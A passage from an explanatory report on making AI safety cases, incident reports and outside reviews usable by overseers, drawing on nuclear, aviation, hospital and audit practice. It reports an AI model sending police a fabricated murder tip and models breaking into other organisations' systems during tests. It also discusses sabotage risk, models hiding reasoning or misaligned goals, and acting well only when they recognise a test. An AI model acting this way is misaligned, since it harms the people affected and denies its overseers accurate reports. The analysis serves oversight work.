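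For an AI model, the head document could contain the top claim with its exact scope, the weakest premises, any unresolved defeaters and the pages where the evidence starts. The full argument would come next, followed by the test reports. In its older guide, ONR warned inspectors about documents that give arguments and evidence but no clear top claims, and said it might not be appropriate to assess them until the claims were clear. The EU's AI Office could likewise ask for the top claims before its specialists spend time on the evidence.

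However, ONR developed this arrangement for readers who know the plant. The main user of a nuclear safety case is the operator, and the guide lists maintenance staff, supervisors and engineers among its readers. It reports no trials testing whether outsiders understand a head document. A legislator would need more definitions than a plant manager, so an AI developer's head document would be harder to keep short.

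### Whether diagrams help readers

ONR does not require a diagram, and tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation. Its guide repeats a warning about "the illusion of pictures" from Tim Kelly, who helped develop GSN. Kelly thought complex, colourful diagrams made both their authors and readers overconfident. He also warned about diagrams with a box stating that all identified hazards have acceptable measures against them, with a reference to a list of hazards, when the real situation is messier.

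*Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* (Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, 2017) reports the most relevant experiment. Sixty-one professionals each received information about threats to an online bank as a table, a diagram with icons, or the same diagram with labelled boxes instead of icons. They had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions, such as which weaknesses could lead to an unauthorised transaction.

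| Format | Share of the items readers listed that were correct | Share of the correct items that readers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 92% | 92% |
| Diagram with labels | 83% | 77% |
| Diagram with icons | 68% | 62% |

Tables did best on harder questions too. But the researchers discarded five questions because they had mistakenly given people with diagrams the wording meant for the table. To answer the remaining questions, readers had to find and connect facts, which may favour tables. They did not have to decide whether an argument was convincing, as the reader of a safety case must. A diagram could be better at showing that three premises depend on the same test.

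Results elsewhere are mixed. *On the Effect of Using SysML Requirement Diagrams to Comprehend Requirements* (2014) reports that adding diagrams to written specifications improved comprehension in two experiments with 87 participants in total. Labunets and colleagues describe earlier work by Stålhane and Sindre in which text was better for identifying some kinds of threat and diagrams were better for understanding a system's inner workings. In an experiment on business processes, students with relevant training learned from both text and a diagram, but students without it improved significantly only with the text.

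None of these experiments tested overseers with a safety case. Until one does, a developer should probably put a table or plain sentences in the head document and keep any diagram for the next layer. The developer should also label each box "claim" or "evidence", because few legislators know what a parallelogram means in GSN.

Neither format guarantees good reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight found a significant number of logical fallacies, with common themes, in three industrial safety cases. Three cases are too few to estimate how common such errors are, and reviewers can disagree about what counts as a fallacy. In the worked argument, a developer would commit a fallacy by writing that the model cannot help novices because no test has shown that it can. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues later published a classification of such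 fallacies under the same title. An overseer could use a list like that without checking the science.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and people who set out to prove something tend to look for evidence in its favour and to overlook or explain away the rest. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies and says that these problems echo Haddon-Cave's criticisms of the Nimrod safety case.

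Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson of the consultancy Noetic Group wrote in a review of her paper that this statement attracted particular attention in the debate after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The statement supports her view less strongly than the argument about bias does, because offshore drilling is dangerous whatever documents a regulator requires.

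Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can deliberately look for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to explore possible defeaters vigorously while they build the case, and to record how they resolved each one so that reviewers can check. A developer could go further and have someone write a *countercase*, an argument for the opposite of the top claim. For the worked argument, that person would try to show that the model can help a novice, probably starting with o3's virology score and the digital tasks that novices completed. Whoever wrote the original case might have been tempted to leave that evidence for an appendix.

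BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for cars and medical devices, says that the notation GSN has limited ways to express doubt, so the company has traditionally prepared two arguments. An author can also list only defeaters that are easy to answer, so someone who doesn't benefit from the release should be able to add defeaters and decide whether the developer has answered them. Kelly thought that organisations too often lacked people with the skill to challenge a case, even when they had people who could write one.

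Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected Haddon-Cave's "Risk Cases". They also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases are bad for developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good case does gather evidence about risks throughout development. That describes how a case should work, but Greenblatt is worried about what companies will do in practice.

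Research cannot yet settle the dispute. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, are sympathetic to the method but consider confirmation bias a credible concern. They found little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same time and money. Most of the support for safety cases comes from interviews with practitioners and accounts of successful projects. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and writes that researchers have shown that producing an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible. If so, a list of defeaters can reduce the bias but will not remove it.

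Habli and colleagues point out that companies are unlikely to pay for two complete safety cases for one system just to compare methods. AI developers could run a cheaper test. They could train a small model with a hidden dangerous behaviour and ask several teams that don't know about the behaviour to write safety cases for the model. Half the teams would also write a countercase. The developers could then count how many teams in each group found the behaviour, and how many overseers noticed the problem from the first page.

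## What should an incident report say first?

An incident report should start with whether the harm is continuing, who has to act, and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. The reader needs these facts to *triage* the report, which means sorting it by urgency. A safety case can wait a week, but an incident report may describe harm that is still happening. If the report starts with the project's history, the reader has to search for the facts that show how urgent it is.

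A better order follows from those decisions:

1. Status: whether the harm has stopped, and how the developer knows.
2. Harm: who or what it affected, and how badly.
3. System and version: the exact model, and the product or test it was running in.
4. What the developer knows, and what it does not know yet.
5. Action requested: who should do what, and by when.
6. The narrative: how it happened, in order.

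If someone outside the company has to act within hours, the title should state the request. The line on harm should distinguish "no harm" from "no harm that we know of", because a developer often cannot see what happened outside its own systems.

The line on the system lets other organisations check whether they have the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened in tests built by the same outside company, which told the model it was in a simulation when it was connected to the internet. Any other developer using that company's tests would have wanted to know this before reading how each intrusion happened.

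### How NASA sorts aviation reports

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send it around 100,000 confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls each year.

According to NASA's descriptions of the programme, staff stamp each report with the date and time, and analysts with long experience in aviation screen it within three working days for hazards that need fixing immediately. When they find one, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, since NASA cannot order a repair. Accounts of accidents and crimes go to the authorities that investigate them. The analysts then match reports about the same event, choose some for fuller study and phone the reporter if anything is unclear. They remove names and other identifying details before a report enters the public database.

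On the form, reporters first fill in short fields about their role, the aircraft, the weather and the airspace. Last, they describe how the problem arose, how they discovered it, what contributed to it and what they did about it.

AI developers could copy the form more easily than AI overseers could copy the screening. NASA's analysts can spot an urgent hazard within a pilot's narrative because they know the work. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable experience with AI models, so whoever writes an AI report has to do more sorting. NASA also warns that its counts do not show how often a problem occurs, because they depend on who chooses to report, and the same limit would apply to any voluntary scheme.

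### What hospitals and device makers have learned

Hospitals have tested whether a fixed order helps a busy person take over a problem. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues studied how junior doctors at nine children's hospitals in North America hand over patients at the end of a shift. The hospitals adopted a method called I-PASS, in which the departing doctor first says how ill the patient is, then gives a summary, a list of things to do, and what to do if the patient gets worse. The arriving doctor repeats the main points back.

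The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries caused by care fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

The order of the items may not explain the whole drop in errors. The hospitals also trained their staff, watched handovers and gave feedback, and there was no comparison group. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The handovers were also between doctors, whereas an AI developer may be writing to a police sergeant. Still, a developer can easily borrow two parts of I-PASS by adding a line on what to do if things turn out worse than expected, and by phoning the recipient and asking them to repeat the request.

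When an incident report leaves out basic facts, readers may be unable to tell whether AI contributed to the problem. Manufacturers and hospitals send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Handley, Krevat and colleagues examined 429 of these reports about devices that use AI in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024). They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them. Another 148, about a third of the total, contained too little information to tell.

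If a report doesn't say what caused an error, nobody can prioritize it by how likely the error is to recur. If the AI caused the error, every hospital with the same software may have the problem, but if a loose cable caused it, probably only one does.

How people were using the system also matters. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 safety events involving devices that use machine learning. Only 7% arose from the way someone used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm as events in which the device itself went wrong. An AI developer who reports only the model's output could therefore miss the kind of problem that is more likely to cause harm.

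Some gaps in incident reports come from the form. Babic, Cohen and colleagues reviewed the FDA's reporting system in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) and found it insufficient for judging whether AI devices are safe. The FDA designed its categories for hardware that breaks, so they fit poorly when software works as designed but the patient population has changed since the software was trained.

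### What developers have to report

The main reporting schemes for general-purpose AI differ in how much they require at the start.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | OECD common framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Model for governments to adopt |
| First deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | None |
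| Contents of the first report | Four items | Seven items | 29 fields, seven of them mandatory |
| Later reports | Optional amendments | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved; a final report within 60 days after that | Left to each country |

SB 53 has the shortest list. Its text on CounselStack requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official would know from the last item whether to check the risk summaries that large developers must also submit, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But none of the four items covers whether the harm has stopped, which model version was involved or what the developer wants done. Cal OES could add these to its form, because the law sets only a minimum.

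Lawyers do not fully agree on who has to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) puts the duty on large developers, while ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* puts it on all developers of frontier models. ZwillGen appears to be right, since the official summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text* uses "a frontier developer" for this duty and reserves "large" for others. Members of the public can also file reports, many of which will be less complete than a company's.

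California's SB 53 covers few incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine lists death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model. It also lists harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which California defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so SB 53 may not have required a report. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the EU's Code calls for a first report within five days.

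The Code comes closest to the order a triaging reader needs. A first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, what the provider has done, and what it recommends the authorities do. The provider can report the root cause later. A provider following this list would still be wise to move the chain of events to the end.

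The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published its framework in 2025 so that governments could compare incidents across borders. Most of the fields are optional, so someone who knows little about an incident can still file a report. But if reporters leave most of those fields blank, analysts will have the same trouble as those who read the FDA's files.

In their Carnegie study, Ziosi and coauthors say that how California triages incident information is one of the early choices that will affect how it manages risk for years. They also urge the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Adding one field, "Is the harm continuing?", would serve both aims, since an official could sort reports by the answer.

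### The false tip in Philadelphia

In a test Anthropic was running in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. The instructions forbade it to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid sending forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the form.

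The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the fullest timeline.

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude sends the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic alerts the police | 81 |
| 8 October | The two sides meet | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

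The police had known nothing about the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then searched the website's records and found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the tip, because nobody was hurt. Even if it had, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline, which would have run from 28 September to 13 October. The EU's deadlines also start only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that takes ten weeks to notice an incident can therefore still report it on time, so every report should give the date of discovery next to the date of the incident. Anthropic could have saved at most nine days by writing to the police sooner, because the other 72 days passed before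 it discovered the incident.

The public report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers several incidents. It opens by explaining how it fits among the company's other publications, then lists four categories of behaviour, including "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". It then explains why the organisations' names are withheld and says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". This order suits a researcher who wants to compare behaviours. It would have helped a legislator's aide more to read first that Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal tests, and then to see a table with a row for each incident.

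Anthropic contacted the police separately, and they needed something much shorter. On the day it discovered the tip, the company could have sent a message with the title "An AI model sent you a false homicide tip on 18 July. Please find it and disregard it." The first lines might have been:

| Item | What the police needed to read |
|---|---|
| Status | We have stopped the test that sent the tip. **Unknown:** whether anyone in your department is acting on it. |
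| Harm | None that we know of. **Unknown:** whether detectives have questioned or searched for anyone because of it. |
| System | Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, in an automated test. |
| What we know | The model used the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, on the page about [name of the victim]. It invented the sighting. The tip begins "I may have information regarding this case". |
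| What we are checking | **Unknown:** whether the model sent other tips to you or to another police force. |
| Action requested | Find the tip, mark it as false and tell anyone who has received it. If anyone has acted on it, call [name and number] now. |
| Next update | Within two days, or at once if we find another tip. |

The status line assumes that Anthropic had already shut down the test, which the police say it did after finding the tip. A records clerk could act on this message without knowing what a language model is. The message includes the exact time and the opening words because people get dates wrong. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) dated the tip to 28 July, and a clerk who searched only that day would have found nothing.

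Anthropic's explanation of the model's behaviour belongs in the narrative. The company thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change. Detectives could discard the tip without knowing whether Claude meant to mislead.

An earlier message would have changed nothing, because the spam filter had already caught the tip, but nobody at Anthropic could have known that on 28 September. If the tip had reached a detective, he or she would have had nine days, which is long enough to question the wrong person.

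### Speed and completeness

Anthropic may have spent those nine days checking its facts. According to a note in the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny, Anthropic told the police "as soon as our technical review was complete". The note dates this to 8 October, a day later than the police do. Waiting for a review is attractive because a company that reports too early may alarm people over nothing or have to correct itself in public. An office that receives many false alarms may also stop taking them seriously.

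On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions into other organisations' systems after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. To disclose them quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to search for transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet. The agent missed some, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. These contained a fourth intrusion, dating from January.

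Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, almost six weeks after the first disclosure.

The early report was the better choice despite its wrong count, because waiting for the full search would have left three organisations unaware of break-ins for weeks. Its readers needed to know how far to trust the count. A sentence such as "We have found three cases so far, and our search may have missed some transcripts" would let an overseer act on the three cases without assuming there were no more.

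Regulators handle the tension between speed and completeness by asking for reports in stages. Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems send an incomplete report to meet the deadline and complete it later. The Code of Practice sets a schedule for providers of general-purpose AI models to do the same. California's SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports but does not require it, so the state could be left with only a first version that doesn't identify the root cause.

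Staged reports create more reading for offices that already have too much, so each update needs to open with what has changed. An update on the intrusions could have begun, "Since 30 July we have found a fourth case, from January. We have notified everyone affected." The developer should also use the same reference number in every report and mark any earlier statement that turned out to be wrong. An official who acted on the first report could then see within a minute whether to do anything differently.

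## What can auditors and outside reviewers do for other readers?

Few overseers will read a 186-page risk report, but many could read a two-page review by someone who has. The developer shouldn't write that review, because it wants the model to look safe. An outside reviewer can spend weeks on the full document, question the people who wrote it, and tell other readers which claims held up. Those readers also need to know how much the reviewer saw and who controlled what the reviewer could publish.

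### How financial auditors share out the reading

Accountants have long worked this way. An audit team spends weeks examining a company's contracts, bank records and forecasts, then gives shareholders a report of a few pages. That report used to be almost the same for every company. Auditors gave their opinion on whether the accounts were fair and wrote little about how they had reached it.

Since the end of 2016, international standards have required auditors of listed companies to describe *key audit matters* in their reports. These are the issues that mattered most in that year's audit. For each, the auditor explains why it mattered, what the team did about it and where the related figures are in the accounts. If a company has recently bought a rival, for example, the auditor might list the company's valuation of that business as a key audit matter, because the figure depends on managers'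 forecasts. The auditor can describe a matter this way and still approve the accounts.

Shareholders do not see the layers below. A *completion memorandum* gathers the audit's significant findings so that a senior partner can review them without going through all the files. American rules require such a document, and international standards suggest one. The files themselves, called working papers, must show an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit what the team did, what evidence it found and what it concluded. Someone reviewing an AI system could write in the same layers. A board member would read the key matters, the official in charge of a case would read the memorandum, and another evaluator could check the working papers.

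Research on whether key audit matters help readers has had mixed results. In an eye-tracking experiment published in 2018, Louis-Philippe Sirois, Jean Bédard and Palash Bera found that readers who saw key audit matters turned to the related notes sooner and gave them more attention. But when the auditor listed several matters, readers paid less attention to the rest of the accounts. A reviewer of AI safety documentation who lists three problems should therefore expect overseers to focus on those three and pay less attention to the rest.

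In 2020, Annette Köhler, Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and Jochen Theis reported that a key audit matter changed how investment professionals judged a company. It made no difference to non-professional investors, who seemed to have trouble using it. Most legislators are probably closer to the non-professionals. Elizabeth Gutierrez and colleagues found no significant change in how investors reacted to auditors' reports after Britain introduced longer ones in 2013. Clive Lennox, Jaime Schmidt and Anne Thompson found much the same and suggested that investors already knew about the risks. Few overseers know that much about an AI model before they open the document, so a reviewer may have more to tell them.

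### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, which tested Anthropic's recent models for signs of automated AI research, has also reviewed several of the company's risk documents. METR's access varied across its first three reviews, as did its judgment of how well Anthropic had supported its conclusions.

| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated research section of the February 2026 Risk Report |
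|---|---|---|---|
| Date of review | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| Time from first access to final draft | About 10 weeks | 3 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| Non-public material | Full text, an internal critique, sample test data, one staff interview | Full text, an internal critique, written answers | Survey questions, results of internal monitoring, answers from the previous review |
| Questions | A checklist of assumptions, then five areas in more detail | More than two dozen | A list of disagreements for Anthropic to answer |
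| Does METR agree with the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did Anthropic support it? | Mostly | Several weak points | No |

In each review, METR restates Anthropic's argument before judging it, then puts the main claims in a table, one per row. METR judges separately whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning is sound and whether METR agrees. A hurried reader can therefore see when METR thinks a claim is true but badly supported.

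METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic believed the models were unreliable at long tasks, could not hide their reasoning on complex ones and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests.

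Anthropic revised parts of the report after a follow-up question from METR. The company had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for bad reasoning may learn to hide it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic also found the fourth intrusion while collecting transcripts for METR. In both cases, the company looked harder because an outsider was going to look too.

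METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims in its tables and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could be following bad aims by something like instinct, without writing down anything for a monitor to catch, though METR thought this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

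METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, agreed fully with only 10 of 15 claims. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. A model may behave well because it recognises a test. METR also knew of some minor bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so it suspected there might be more. Its other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

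METR and Anthropic settled several points in private. Anthropic had published a high score for the model's skill at completing hidden tasks, then told METR that the experiment had problems and the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. METR reported both changes in its review, so readers without access to Anthropic could consider them.

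Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after reading METR's draft, and METR published a review of each version. On its website, METR (2026) recommends the review of the original version. That is good advice for an overseer who wants to know how carefully a company checks its own arguments, because in the updated review METR no longer counts two significant issues and six minor ones that Anthropic's changes resolved.

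The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), shows most clearly why reviewers need to give separate verdicts on whether they agree with a conclusion and whether the evidence supports it. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had become too capable for most of the company's tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey in which it asked 16 employees whether, with modest improvements over three months, the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

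The lowest answer on the form was a chance of less than 50%, which covered everything from no chance to nearly even odds. Five people gave higher answers. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

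METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating dangerous research. METR was also uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough. Research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

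An auditor would probably make the survey a key audit matter. For a board member, METR could have written:

> Anthropic's conclusion rests mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer they could give was "less than 50%", and one employee never answered the main question directly. We read the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, but not the conversations themselves. We agree that the risk is very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. See section 3.4.

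### What Anthropic disclosed in August

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". The August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July, raised the equivalent rating, now called misalignment, to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

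Comparing the two reports takes some care. The February ratings are in the last row of a three-page summary table, and Anthropic also narrowed CB-2, its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. CB-2 previously covered any model that could "significantly help" attackers, even if it could not replace a leading specialist. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic explains the change near the start of the August report, but an overseer who checked only whether the threshold was crossed would miss it.

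The most serious disclosure concerned *classifiers*, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from the contractors Anthropic pays to talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers during those months.

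After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attacked a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but says the gap makes it more likely that other problems of this kind remain undiscovered. An outside reviewer could test the first conclusion by reading a random sample of the transcripts that Claude did not flag.

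Anthropic also corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low" because the earlier report had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. No outside reader of that report could have known this. METR could not have corrected the rating either, because it reviewed the sections on sabotage and automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons.

METR might have missed the gap even if it had read those sections. A reviewer who checks an argument step by step can miss something the author never considered. Asking "Do the filters run on every route a person can use to reach the model?" would have been more likely to reveal it. METR's checklist for the pilot contained questions of this type, but they were about the model's training and hidden abilities.

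### Text that readers cannot see

A *redaction* is text that the developer has removed from some readers' version of a document. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted some text because it would have directly helped people misuse the models, and other text because it was too commercially sensitive to justify publishing. METR and many of Anthropic's technical employees could read the full version.

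METR asks four questions about redactions:

- How much has the developer removed, and from which subjects?
- Do its public reasons match what is in the hidden text?
- Is the balance between the company's interests and the public's reasonable?
- Does the hidden text matter to any of METR's disagreements?

METR found the redactions in the pilot report small, clearly marked and justified. It asked Anthropic to summarise some hidden text about how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models, since this affected METR's judgement, and Anthropic added some information. The Opus 4.6 report had five redacted passages. METR would have preferred a fuller label on the one that Anthropic had redacted for public safety, and thought the company could have published some information from one of the five with little downside. Other readers can tell from these small corrections that an outsider has compared the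 hidden text with the company's reasons for hiding it.

Readers have a harder time when a developer removes a whole subject. The February report has an appendix whose title and contents are both redacted, so readers cannot tell which claims it might affect. In the August report, Anthropic redacted one incident entirely. Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft against the company's internal records, and Claude judged this incident among the most informative about how well aligned the models were. It thought Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. Claude has an obvious conflict of interest, which it acknowledged, but here it was criticizing the company.

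Anthropic could have described the incident in one line, with its type, its severity and the claim it bears on. It could also have named an outsider who had read the full account. A reviewer with that access can write a statement like the one at the top of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states there that, except where the report notes it, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A legislator can use that statement without knowing what was redacted.

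### What readers need to know about the reviewer

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators report six things about their own work. It examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important facts, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. The headings below come from the proposal, and the entries describe METR's May 2026 review.

| Heading | What a reader needs to know | METR's review |
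|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Who did the work, and what do they know? | METR, which says it lacks the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate one of Anthropic's assumptions |
| Scope | What did they examine? | One section of the report, covering Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
| Methodology | How did they reach their verdicts? | They chose five notable claims and judged the information, the reasoning and the conclusion |
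| Resource access | What could they see? | The survey questions and other internal evidence, but only summaries of the follow-up conversations |
| Process integrity | Who could influence the result? | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it, but did neither |
| Review mechanisms | Who checked the review? | Anthropic saw drafts; METR published the original and updated versions |

A hurried reader would have seen from the scope row that neither the report section nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic had by the time the review came out.

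A full card would also mention that AI companies give METR access to their models and *tokens*, the units in which they charge for use. METR discloses this on its website. METR's work would be harder if a company withdrew this support, though the arrangement does not show that METR is biased. *Audit Cards* is based on interviews and a study of literature and rules, so it is still unclear whether seeing such a card would make readers trust a dependent reviewer less.

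### When a review can mislead

METR depends on developers for tokens and, in some cases, for permission to publish. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews in March and May. It did not, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if none had appeared. A company's managers, by contrast, cannot veto its financial auditor's report. METR wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions, and by November the published terms mentioned only a right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether the redacted text mattered to METR's findings.

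A reviewer also has to take some answers on trust. In the pilot, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into its newer model. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. METR could publish its questions but not Anthropic's answers, so a second evaluator could not repeat the work from the public record. An experienced auditor could do that from good working papers. A regulator has more power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

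Reviewers can be as short of time as the people they write for. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work on the August report as "relatively lightweight". They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR published their review 67 days after the public version came out. METR's team had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. The team agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Overseers learned this almost four months after the date it applied to, and four days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

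An earlier request could shorten that delay. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports. Since 29 April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of its board, has also had the authority to request such a review. The Trust had not done so when the August report came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he would at least make the request next time. The Trust could ask for the review before publication and choose a section that no outsider has examined, which in February would have been the one on biology.

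Some readers may also read a favourable review instead of the documentation. In May, a journalist could have written truthfully that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and left out that METR found the evidence inadequate. Doctors who read slanted abstracts made a similar mistake about treatments. METR put both judgements in one sentence of its summary, which makes it harder to quote one without the other. Its tables are easier to misread, because most entries in the "Agreement with claim" column are "Agree".

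Even a careful reviewer may accept a step in an argument that another expert would reject. In March, METR agreed that if each of eight listed routes to sabotage carried little risk, the overall risk was low. Mowshowitz rejected much the same step in the August report, on the grounds that ruling out eight dangers Anthropic had thought of does not rule out others. He had no inside access and found some of the claims about training hard to judge, but he could make this objection from the published text alone. A board member who read only METR's account would not have known that anyone disputed the step. A board with time for four pages should therefore probably read two from each of two reviewers.

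## Can overseers use AI to read the documents?

An outside review may arrive months after a release, so overseers who must act sooner may ask an AI assistant to read a long document for them. They could ask it to find a passage, summarise the document, or judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Current models are good at finding passages, and an overseer can check a quotation in seconds. The models' summaries tend to make findings sound broader than they are, and their judgements are weakest when the evidence is incomplete, which is when an overseer most needs help.

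Nearly all tests so far have used scientific papers, which are much shorter than a 300-page system card, so AI assistants may do worse on the documents overseers receive.

### Finding a passage

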